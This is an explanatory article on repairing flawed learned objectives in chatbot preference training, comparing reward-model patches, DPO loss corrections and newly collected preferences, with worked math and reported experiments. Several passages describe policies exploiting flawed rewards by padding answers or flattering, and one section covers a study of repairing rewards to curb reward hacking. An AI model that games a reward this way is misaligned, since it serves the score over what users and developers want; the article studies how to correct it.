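# Correcting a flawed learned objective: patching a reward model or collecting new preferences

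## Reward models, direct methods and the ways to repair them

Preference training is a late stage in making a chatbot. Developers show people, or sometimes another AI model, two responses to the same prompt, record which one they pick, and adjust a language model to produce more responses of the kind they pick. The resulting model, which users talk to, is called the policy. The system's learned objective is whatever training has taught it to score highly, and this can differ from what the raters had in mind.

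Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) stores the learned objective in a separate network, the reward model, which gives each response a numerical score. Direct methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. This difference matters a good deal when developers have to correct a flawed objective.

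A chatbot that pads its answers might reply to a one-line question with five paragraphs. According to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), raters often favour detail, so the longer response tends to win, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then learns to write at length. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that a long answer can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone who is judging quickly, and that training fits the average taste of many raters. The difference in length can be slight. In a public set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, the preferred answers average 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the others 75.7, according to Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Length is a flaw here because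 the learned objective rewards it against the developers' wishes. Flattery and verbal tics can be flaws in the same sense.

To repair a flawed learned objective, developers have to find the cause, change the objective, update the policy to match, and check for regressions, where previously good behaviour has become worse. The third step is easy to forget, but a corrected reward model doesn't help users until developers train the policy against it.

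Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced longer answers mainly to the reward models, and the models' bias to length biases in the preference data, so a repair could start with either the model or the data. But some of the preference for length is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate a full explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that some prompts explicitly ask for a long answer. Developers want to remove only the preference for length that quality doesn't explain, which they cannot measure directly from the data.

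### From pairs to a reward model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label that marks the better one. Raters often judge the pair on a five- or eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert says the common practice is to reduce this to a win or loss. A strong language model now supplies the label in many datasets. When a task has a checkable answer, developers can also build pairs automatically from a right answer and a wrong one.

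The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the pairs fix a response's score only relative to other responses to the same prompt. (The derivation of DPO depends on this.)

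The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters judge answers on one common scale, with some noise. If half the raters love long answers and half hate them, long and short answers get equal scores, just as they would if no rater cared about length. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) list the assumption of uniform preferences as a weakness of conventional DPO, because it can bias the policy towards the majority's preferences. A reward model with a single Bradley-Terry score makes the same assumption.

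To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into one number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the response that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost. For each pair the network minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

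This loss falls as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's. If longer responses win more often than their quality warrants, the loss also falls when the score rises with length, so the network will learn to score longer responses higher. A win-or-loss label alone doesn't record the rater's reasons for choosing a response.

### From the reward model to the policy

The next stage trains the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began. The starting point is the reference model, normally the same language model after it has learned to follow instructions. With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the objective is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty:

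$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

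This problem has an exact solution, and the argument for it is short. Put both terms under one average, divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign. The task is now to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. That is the same as the KL divergence between $\pi$ and a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, apart from a constant that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

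$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

In words, the optimal policy takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. An invented example gives a feel for the sizes. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and let a padded answer score 0.2 higher than a concise one of equal quality. The policy then favours the padded answer over the concise one by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, compared with the reference model. A small tilt in the scores can become a large one in behaviour. (Training only approximates the optimum, so a real policy may stop short of this.)

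*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to define a flaw. It expresses the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept the reward responds to, such as helpfulness or safety. A flaw is a term for a concept that only happened to correlate with the raters' choices, such as padding. The decomposition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which is doubtful for length, because adding detail makes a response longer.

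### Training the policy on pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by reading the solution backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms of the formula above and solving for $r$ gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which is expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to one prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels. What remains is the probability of a rater's choice in terms of the policy and the reference model alone. The part of the formula that survives is the implicit reward:

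$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

It takes the place of the score in the reward-model loss above, so for each pair DPO trains the policy itself to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A response's implicit reward is positive if the policy gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the probability is lower.

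A DPO-trained chatbot has a learned objective, an implicit reward that developers can compute for any response by comparing the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give it. They can't edit this reward separately, because it depends on the policy's weights and the reference model stays fixed. The only way to lower the score of padded answers is therefore to make the policy less likely to write them.

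Rafailov and colleagues also treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, since such functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that DPO can express. DPO's implicit reward could therefore learn the same flaws from the data as a reward model could, such as a preference for longer answers.

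Each DPO training step is meant to raise the probability of the winning response and lower that of the losing one. The step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the losing response. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall even when both probabilities fall, as long as the losing response's falls further. Lambert describes this as a recognised weakness of DPO. Researchers suspect that the lost probability moves to responses outside the training data, which would make regressions after a repair harder to predict.

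In control problems such as robotics, the same approach replaces the reward with a Q-function, the total reward expected after taking an action in a given state. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) shows that for a fixed policy each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so researchers can fit a Q-function to the preferences without a reward network. The method reduces to DPO when there is only one decision to make. *From r to Q* (2024) rederives DPO token by token, with the language model as the Q-function.

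### The repairs

A patch changes an explicit reward by editing its scores, retraining the reward model or adding a term. Developers must then reoptimise, which means training the policy again under the changed reward. Recollection means gathering new preference pairs aimed at the flaw. A data edit relabels, filters or rewrites existing pairs without asking raters for anything new. A loss correction leaves the pairs unchanged and adds a term to a direct method's loss.

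| Repair | New human judgement it needs | What developers train again |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the reward model's scores | None on individual responses | The policy |
| Retrain the reward model | None if a data edit or a changed loss removes the flaw; otherwise new pairs | The reward model, then the policy |
| Add a term to the reward | None for a feature that a program can count, such as length; labelled examples for most others | The scorer for the new term, if it is a learned one, then the policy |
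| Recollect pairs | New comparisons aimed at the flaw | The policy under a direct method; the reward model and then the policy under RLHF |
| Edit existing pairs | None on individual responses | The policy under a direct method; the reward model and then the policy under RLHF |
| Correct the loss | None on individual responses | The policy |

"None" in the middle column needs a qualification. A developer still has to judge whether a feature is unwanted and how strongly to discourage it, but does this once, while raters make thousands of judgements.

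Editing the scores is the lightest patch. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) splits a reward model's score into an underlying true reward and a bias that depends on a measurable characteristic, such as length. It estimates the bias by assuming that it changes only slowly with the characteristic, then subtracts it. This requires no new data or reward model. But if useful answers also tend to be longer, an estimate that cannot separate the effects of length and usefulness will remove part of the reward for being useful.

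An added term does something similar in the open. Bhalla and colleagues write the new reward as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. For length, $s$ can be a token count. For something like flattery it has to come from a trained detector, for instance a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations, and then the repair is only as good as the detector.

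Retraining the reward model can fix the flaw only if the preference pairs or the loss change first, because the same loss on the same pairs would teach the same flaw again.

With a direct method there is no score to subtract from, so the correction has to enter through the loss. Park and colleagues worked this out for length. They started from the reward $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty, and repeated the DPO derivation. Solving for $r$ now leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$, and this one does not cancel, because the two responses differ in length. The loss becomes

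$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01, the strength used for dialogue, and the winning response is 100 tokens longer. The new terms then add 1 inside the sigmoid, so at the start of training the loss already gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%. Because length accounts for much of that choice, the pair has less effect on the policy. Where the rater picked the shorter response, the sign flips and the pair has more effect. This correction uses only the pairs that the developers already had.

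Developers can also aim for the same effect by editing the data. They can drop or down-weight pairs whose label an unwanted feature seems to explain, or cut the padding out of winning responses. Another option is inoculation prompting, where the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as a very long answer. The policy can then learn to write long answers when asked instead of as a general habit, and developers remove the request before deployment. Bhalla and colleagues group filtering, inoculation prompting and the subtracted reward term with activation steering, which shifts the policy's internal activations towards the unwanted concept during training to reduce the pressure on it to learn that concept. Steering doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table, but it is closest to a loss correction because the pairs and their labels stay the same.

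Collecting new preferences is the only repair that always adds new evidence about what people want. To correct padding, the useful pairs would compare a concise answer with a long one that adds nothing, and would include prompts where the extra detail is worth having. This requires new responses as well as new labels. Lambert reports that teams disagree about where the responses should come from. Some hold that part of them must come from the model being trained, while others think the contrast between the better and the worse response matters more than which model wrote them.

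Both repairs can work for teams that train a reward model and for teams that use direct methods such as DPO. The same human comparisons can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO, as Wu's survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) observes, so a batch of new pairs about padding is just as useful for retraining a reward model as for retraining a policy. Lambert describes a variant of DPO in which a reward model labels fresh responses and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. A team that uses this variant could patch the reward model and pass the correction to the policy through the newly labeled pairs.

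## What theory says about a correction

The formula for the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If developers correct the reward by a known amount, simple algebra gives both the new best policy and the equivalent change to a direct method's loss.

### Adding a correction to the reward

Suppose a team has a flawed reward $r$ and adds a correction $g(x,y)$, which is negative where the old score was too generous. Putting $r+g$ into the formula splits the exponential in two:

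$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The first two factors are the old best policy, up to a constant. So the patch multiplies the old policy by $\exp(g/\beta)$, and dividing by the average of that factor makes the probabilities add up to one again:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(g(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\exp\big(g(x,y')/\beta\big)\big]}$$

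In the decomposition by concept that Bhalla and colleagues use, subtracting one concept's score from the reward divides that concept's factor out of the policy formula, so we can predict what the patch will do without understanding the rest of the reward.

In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. A correct answer should get a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.5, but the reward model adds a bonus of 1 to long answers. The patch sets $g=-1$ on the two long answers and $g=0$ on the short one.

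| Answer | Flawed reward | Patched reward | Flawed policy, $\beta=0.5$ | Patched policy, $\beta=0.5$ | Flawed policy, $\beta=0.1$ | Patched policy, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.00005 | 0.498 |
| Long, correct | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.993 | 0.498 |
| Long, wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

At $\beta=0.5$ the correction factor for a long answer is $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, which reduces 0.67 to 0.09 and 0.24 to 0.03. These two values and the short answer's 0.09 add up to 0.21, and dividing each of the three by 0.21 gives the patched column. The flaw had also reduced accuracy, since the flawed policy gave the long wrong answer almost three times as often as the short correct one. The patch makes the short correct answer the more likely of the two, and it doesn't change the odds between the two long answers.

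At $\beta=0.1$ the same bonus makes the short answer so rare that the flawed policy gives it about once in 22,000 samples. In theory, multiplying by $\exp(g/\beta)$ still restores the short answer, however rare it was. Training may not, because reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the policy, and a thousand samples have only about a 4% chance of including the short answer.

The other samples don't help either. The trainer effectively scores each sampled response by its reward minus the penalty term $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. At the old optimum, the penalty term equals the old reward minus a constant, so after the patch the net score is $g$ plus a constant. Both long answers have $g=-1$ and therefore the same net score, so training has no signal to move the policy until it samples the short answer.

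This is a reason to reoptimise from the reference model, which gives the short answer a third of the time, rather than from the flawed policy. Doing so requires repeating all of policy training. The example somewhat overstates the danger, because a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so short answers to other prompts could make a short answer to this one more likely.

### The matching correction for a direct method

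A team that uses DPO can reach the same optimum through the loss. Assume the raters' choices reflect $r+b$, where $r$ is what the developers want and $b$ is a bonus they don't want. Under the Bradley-Terry model the winner $y_w$ beats the loser $y_l$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)+b(x,y_w)-b(x,y_l)\big)$$

The team wants the policy that is best for $r$ alone. For that policy, the difference in $r$ between two responses to one prompt equals the difference in implicit reward, since $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels as before. Substituting the implicit reward $\hat r$ for $r$, and leaving $b$ as it is, gives the loss

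$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)+b(x,y_w)-b(x,y_l)\big)$$

With enough data and an unrestricted policy, this loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the raters' choices. That happens when the differences in $\hat r$ equal those in $r$, so the policy learns $r$ without the bonus. The length correction that Park and colleagues derived is the case where $b$ is a constant times the number of tokens. To correct another flaw, the team needs a way to score $b$ on the responses it already has, but no new labels.

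In the example, the long correct answer has a bonus of 1, so raters choose it over the short correct answer 73% of the time. Ordinary DPO fits those choices by giving the long answer an implicit reward that is higher by 1, which at $\beta=0.5$ makes it $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the short one (0.67 against 0.09 in the table). The corrected loss accounts for the 73% through $b$, so the two implicit rewards can stay equal.

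The correction does this by balancing pairs against each other. Each pair still pushes the policy towards its winner, but at the start of training the push has a weight of 0.27 if the long answer won and 0.73 if the short answer won. The long answer won 73 pairs for every 27 that the short answer won, so the pushes towards and away from length cancel.

Getting $b$ right matters as much here as getting $g$ right in a reward model. The labels determine only the sum $r+b$, so the developers need a judgement from outside the labels about how much of it is a flaw. If their estimate is $\hat b$, the policy learns $r+b-\hat b$, and dividing by $\beta$ magnifies the error $b-\hat b$. Overestimating the bonus by 0.2 makes the short answer 1.5 times as likely as the long one even at $\beta=0.5$.

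Correcting a policy on some prompts can also make it worse on others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) considers a reference model that already answers some prompts ideally and others badly. It proves, under fairly mild assumptions about the labelled responses, that if a DPO-type loss brings the policy closer to the ideal on the bad prompts, the loss must also move the policy away from the ideal on the good ones. The loss depends on the policy only through its ratio to the reference model, and for almost any preference data, moving that ratio away from one can lower the loss on good and bad prompts alike.

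This bears on a team that takes its current chatbot as the reference model and trains it on new pairs covering both kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning with the same reference model, penalty and preferences has the same ideal optimum, so having a reward model doesn't solve the problem. An additive patch can avoid it in principle. The team keeps the original reference model and sets $g$ to zero on prompts where nothing was wrong, and the best policy for those prompts stays the same. (Hu and colleagues define the ideal as a policy whose probabilities reflect human preferences in proportion, so a policy that gives an already favoured answer even more often counts as worse. Many developers would not mind that.)

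### How new pairs dilute an old flaw

Collecting new preferences doesn't require a formula for the unwanted bonus, but the old pairs usually stay in the dataset. Suppose raters compared pairs of equally good answers and chose the longer one 62% of the time. If the answers differ only in length, a reward model will learn a bonus of $\log(0.62/0.38)$, about 0.49, for the longer one. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy then favours the longer answer by a factor of about 130.

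Now the team collects $m$ new comparisons from raters who are indifferent to length, so each side wins half. The longer answer's share of wins in the pooled data is

$$\frac{0.62\,n+0.5\,m}{n+m}$$

With as many new pairs as old ones, the share is 56%, and with nine times as many, it is 51.2%. It never reaches 50%, however many pairs the team buys. At $\beta=0.1$, the remaining tilt in the policy is a factor of about 11 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so unbiased labels help, but inefficiently.

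The team needs far fewer new pairs if the shorter answer always wins. Setting $0.62n/(n+m)$ to one half gives $m=0.24n$, so 24,000 new pairs would offset 100,000 old ones. If the longer answer still wins a share $p$ of the new pairs, the team needs $0.12n/(0.5-p)$ of them, or $0.6n$ at $p=0.3$. But a rater who always picks the shorter of two equally good answers isn't giving a neutral judgement, so the team would have to tell raters to break ties that way or write pairs in which the extra length is plainly padding. If the shorter answer always wins, the team would also have to stop at $0.24n$ new pairs, because adding more would create a bias towards short answers.

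Deleting $0.24n$ of the old comparisons that the longer answer won achieves the same balance without new labels, leaving longer and shorter answers with $0.38n$ wins each. Giving the old pairs less weight also reduces how much they dilute the new ones. All of this assumes that the model treats old and new pairs as one population. If the new prompts look different, it could learn to give short answers to those and keep padding its answers to the others.

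The choice of responses matters as well as the number of labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, bound how far a learned reward can misjudge a policy that differs from the one that produced the training data. Up to constants, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a response, $N$ is the number of scored responses, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the data. If a dataset contains few concise answers, a policy that has just learned to be concise has a large $C$, and its scores are least reliable on the concise answers that the correction taught it to give.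 If $C$ is four times as large, the same guarantee requires four times as much data.

Jia and colleagues prove this bound for responses with a total score and extend their approach to preference pairs. They show that how much data DPO needs also depends on coverage of single steps. Earlier analyses required coverage of whole responses, which can be exponentially more demanding. Whichever method a team uses, it has reason to include in its data responses like those it hopes the corrected policy will write.

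### Learning the correction from preferences

In the cases so far, the developers knew $g$ or $b$, but often they know only that the reward is wrong somewhere. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study this case for agents that make sequences of decisions, such as controlling traffic or dosing insulin. In their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, they write the true reward as a handwritten proxy plus an unknown correction $g$. This assumes nothing about the true reward, since any reward can be written this way. They hope $g$ is simpler to learn than the full reward.

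The method trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a baseline policy that the developer supplies, and collects a preference between the two runs. It then fits $g$ with a loss of three terms. The first is the usual preference loss on the repaired reward. The second keeps $g$ near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The third keeps $g$ near zero for the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the worse run. This suits proxies that score bad behaviour too highly, which the paper describes as the usual case in reward hacking. The last two terms shrink over the rounds in case the proxy has other faults.

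Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two main results about the method. One bounds its regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds by not using the best policy from the start. When the true value of a run is a linear function of $d$ known features and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, regret grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt T$. Up to constants, this bound matches the one for an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues that learns from preferences without a proxy. It is slightly looser, by a factor $C_1$ that comes from how the repair method picks its comparisons.

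The theorem doesn't prove that repairing an existing reward takes fewer preference labels than learning one from scratch. The regret bound doesn't shrink when the existing reward is nearly right, although one would expect a small error to take fewer labels to fix than a large one. In the paper's simulations, the method did need far fewer labels than learning from scratch, but those runs used a simpler version without the optimistic exploration that the bound requires.

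The other result concerns that simpler version. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the baseline under the true reward. The proof is short when the labels compare runs by how far each falls below the best possible behaviour. A policy optimal for the repaired reward has no shortfall under that reward, so no baseline run can rank above its runs. If the baseline were truly better, some label would rank a baseline run above one of the policy's runs, and the repaired reward would have to agree with that label, which is a contradiction.

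The argument requires strong assumptions. The labels must be free of noise, someone must compare every run of the policy with every run of the baseline, and the repaired reward must fit every label. The policy must also be exactly optimal for the repaired reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge they can't ensure in practice. Their simulated labels were noisy and depended on total reward, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to their experiments. The guarantee is also weak when the baseline performs poorly.

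### Whether a reward model learns more from the same labels

If a team does have to collect preferences, it can train a reward model on them and then optimise the policy against it, as in RLHF, or train the policy on them directly, as in DPO. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods return the same policy in an idealised setting. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards. Training must also be exact, and the policy class must contain the relevant optimum. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however poorly they cover the possible responses. A reward model trained on the pairs can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs themselves.

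Their experiments nonetheless found an advantage for using a reward model. They trained two Pythia policies to summarise posts, using the same starting model, human labels, optimiser and settings. One policy trained directly on the labelled pairs. For the other, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the second policy's summaries to be better. A reward model trained on the same labels could even improve a policy already trained on those labels with DPO.

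Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. On their account, training finds a simple reward from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards. As evidence, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. They call their explanation the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

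Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the policy and the reward model can both represent what they need to. They compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. If both are too limited, either method can do better. They reproduced the predicted orderings with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, weakening the policy by freezing half its layers and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. In a repair, a small reward model that cannot distinguish padding from useful detail will therefore limit any patch built on it, and a large policy trained directly on the same pairs might do better.

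With limited data, a reward model can provably have a lower estimation error than DPO, even when both the reward model and the policy could represent the truth. In one constructed task, a response has two tokens, and the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of the first. From $n$ pairs, a reward model can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. Because a policy writes one token at a time, its probability for the first token has to reflect the reward that later tokens may bring, which depends on how the reference model tends to continue. A reward that uses a few features can therefore turn into a policy that uses all of them. A length penalty, for example, is one number per response in a reward model, but a policy has to express it as small changes to many next-token probabilities.

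It is hard to judge how much this matters in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, so the reward model's rate is better by a factor of 2.4, ignoring constants that could erase the difference. The $k\log d/n$ rate also needs an estimator limited to $k$ features, which takes a lot of computation. They prove only a $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ rate for the efficient alternative. Their lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more, and in that range the efficient estimator's bound is never below it. In a simpler linear model that treats a response as a single choice, the two routes need equally many samples. In their small experiments, with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, the reward model did outperform DPO as data became scarcer.

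### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A correction also has to carry over to responses that were not in the training pairs. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares how explicit and implicit reward models, trained from the same language models on the same pairs, rank new responses. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens.

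They work out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed. For the explicit model the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{w}-h_{l}\big\rangle$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the new response, the winner and the loser. The score rises if the new response resembles the winner more than the loser. Since these representations largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of the winner should gain too. For the implicit reward a similar sum runs over pairs of tokens, and each term has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. The coefficient is positive when the two tokens match, and it can be negative when they differ. Raising the winner's reward can thus lower the reward of a paraphrase with the same meaning.

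In the extreme case, where every training response is one token long, they prove that the implicit reward ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, at 50% accuracy. The explicit model can rank them correctly if its representations separate good responses from bad ones. In an experiment with longer responses, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models kept 100% accuracy, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

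The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data, and they did not all go in the same direction. The accuracies below are averages over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
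| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Other maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit rewards did ten points better when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

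Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do worse because the policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit models recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit ones, but never produced a correct route. This is evidence against the idea that implicit models rank answers less accurately because generating them is hard. They accept that this difficulty may still help explain why policies trained with DPO do worse than those trained with RLHF, the gap that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain.

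None of these tests corrected a flaw, but they suggest how a correction might fail. Suppose a team trains a chatbot with DPO on pairs that penalise opening with "Great question!". The policy will learn to avoid those words, but it may not learn to avoid "What a thoughtful thing to ask" and could even become more likely to write it. A reward model trained on the same pairs is more likely to give both phrases a lower score. A team that uses a direct method would therefore want pairs that express the flaw in many wordings. A loss correction also needs this variety, because even a perfect score for $b$ affects the policy only through the responses in the dataset. The table gives no reason to prefer the explicit model for a correction that has to carry over from chat to code.

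### What happens short of the optimum

Most of these results assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and many assume that the models can represent the true reward or the best policy. The most important assumption for a repair is that training reaches the optimum. The tilt formula compares two fully trained policies and doesn't describe how training moves from one to the other. Developers often stop reinforcement learning well before the optimum, so the flaw affects the policy less than the formula predicts and a patch has less to undo.

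Starting from a flawed policy makes the optimum harder to reach. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that reinforcement learning slows down when the rewards of a policy's own samples vary little. In the three-answer example at $\beta=0.1$, the patched reward has a variance of 0.056 across samples from the reference model. Its variance is 0.0017, about a thirtieth as large, across samples from the flawed policy, because nearly all of those are the same long answer.

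Direct methods have the opposite problem, because training can go too far. The loss correction relies on pairs that favour length and pairs that favour brevity cancelling out. But most datasets label each pair only once, and a large policy can fit each pair individually. If the longer answer won a pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy favours that answer more, even when $b$ already accounts for the rater's choice. A policy that memorises its training pairs would therefore eventually learn the preference for length on them, despite the correction. The correction depends on stopping early enough, or on having enough similar pairs that the policy has to average over them.

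## Experiments that correct the reward model

Researchers have patched reward models by subtracting a number from their finished scores, editing their internal activations, or retraining them on pairs written to expose a flaw. None of these patches needs new human preferences, unlike the correction that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn from comparisons. Most of the experiments test only the reward model, so they show whether its scores improved but not whether a policy trained on those scores would behave better.

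### Subtracting the effect of length

For post-hoc calibration, developers take a batch of responses that the reward model has scored, plot score against length and fit a smooth curve. If $\hat m(|y|)$ is the height of the curve at the length of response $y$, the corrected score is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat m(|y|)$$

The curve comes from locally weighted regression. Around each length, the regression fits a straight line to the nearby responses, giving the closest ones more weight, and then refits with less weight on outliers. A response keeps a high score only if it scored above the average for its length.

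Calibration needs scored responses but no labels. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports that a few hundred responses are enough, although its main experiments used between 5,970 and about 300,000. Calibrating the largest batch took 30 seconds on a single CPU.

The experiments covered 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character only reduced it to 0.21, because reward models use different scales and no single penalty works for all of them. Accuracy rose for most models. The best version applied the fixed penalty first and then the curve, and raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average. Four models lost accuracy, by about a point at most. Applying the same procedure to formatting, with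 a count of headings, lists and bold text in place of length, raised accuracy by almost 2 points.

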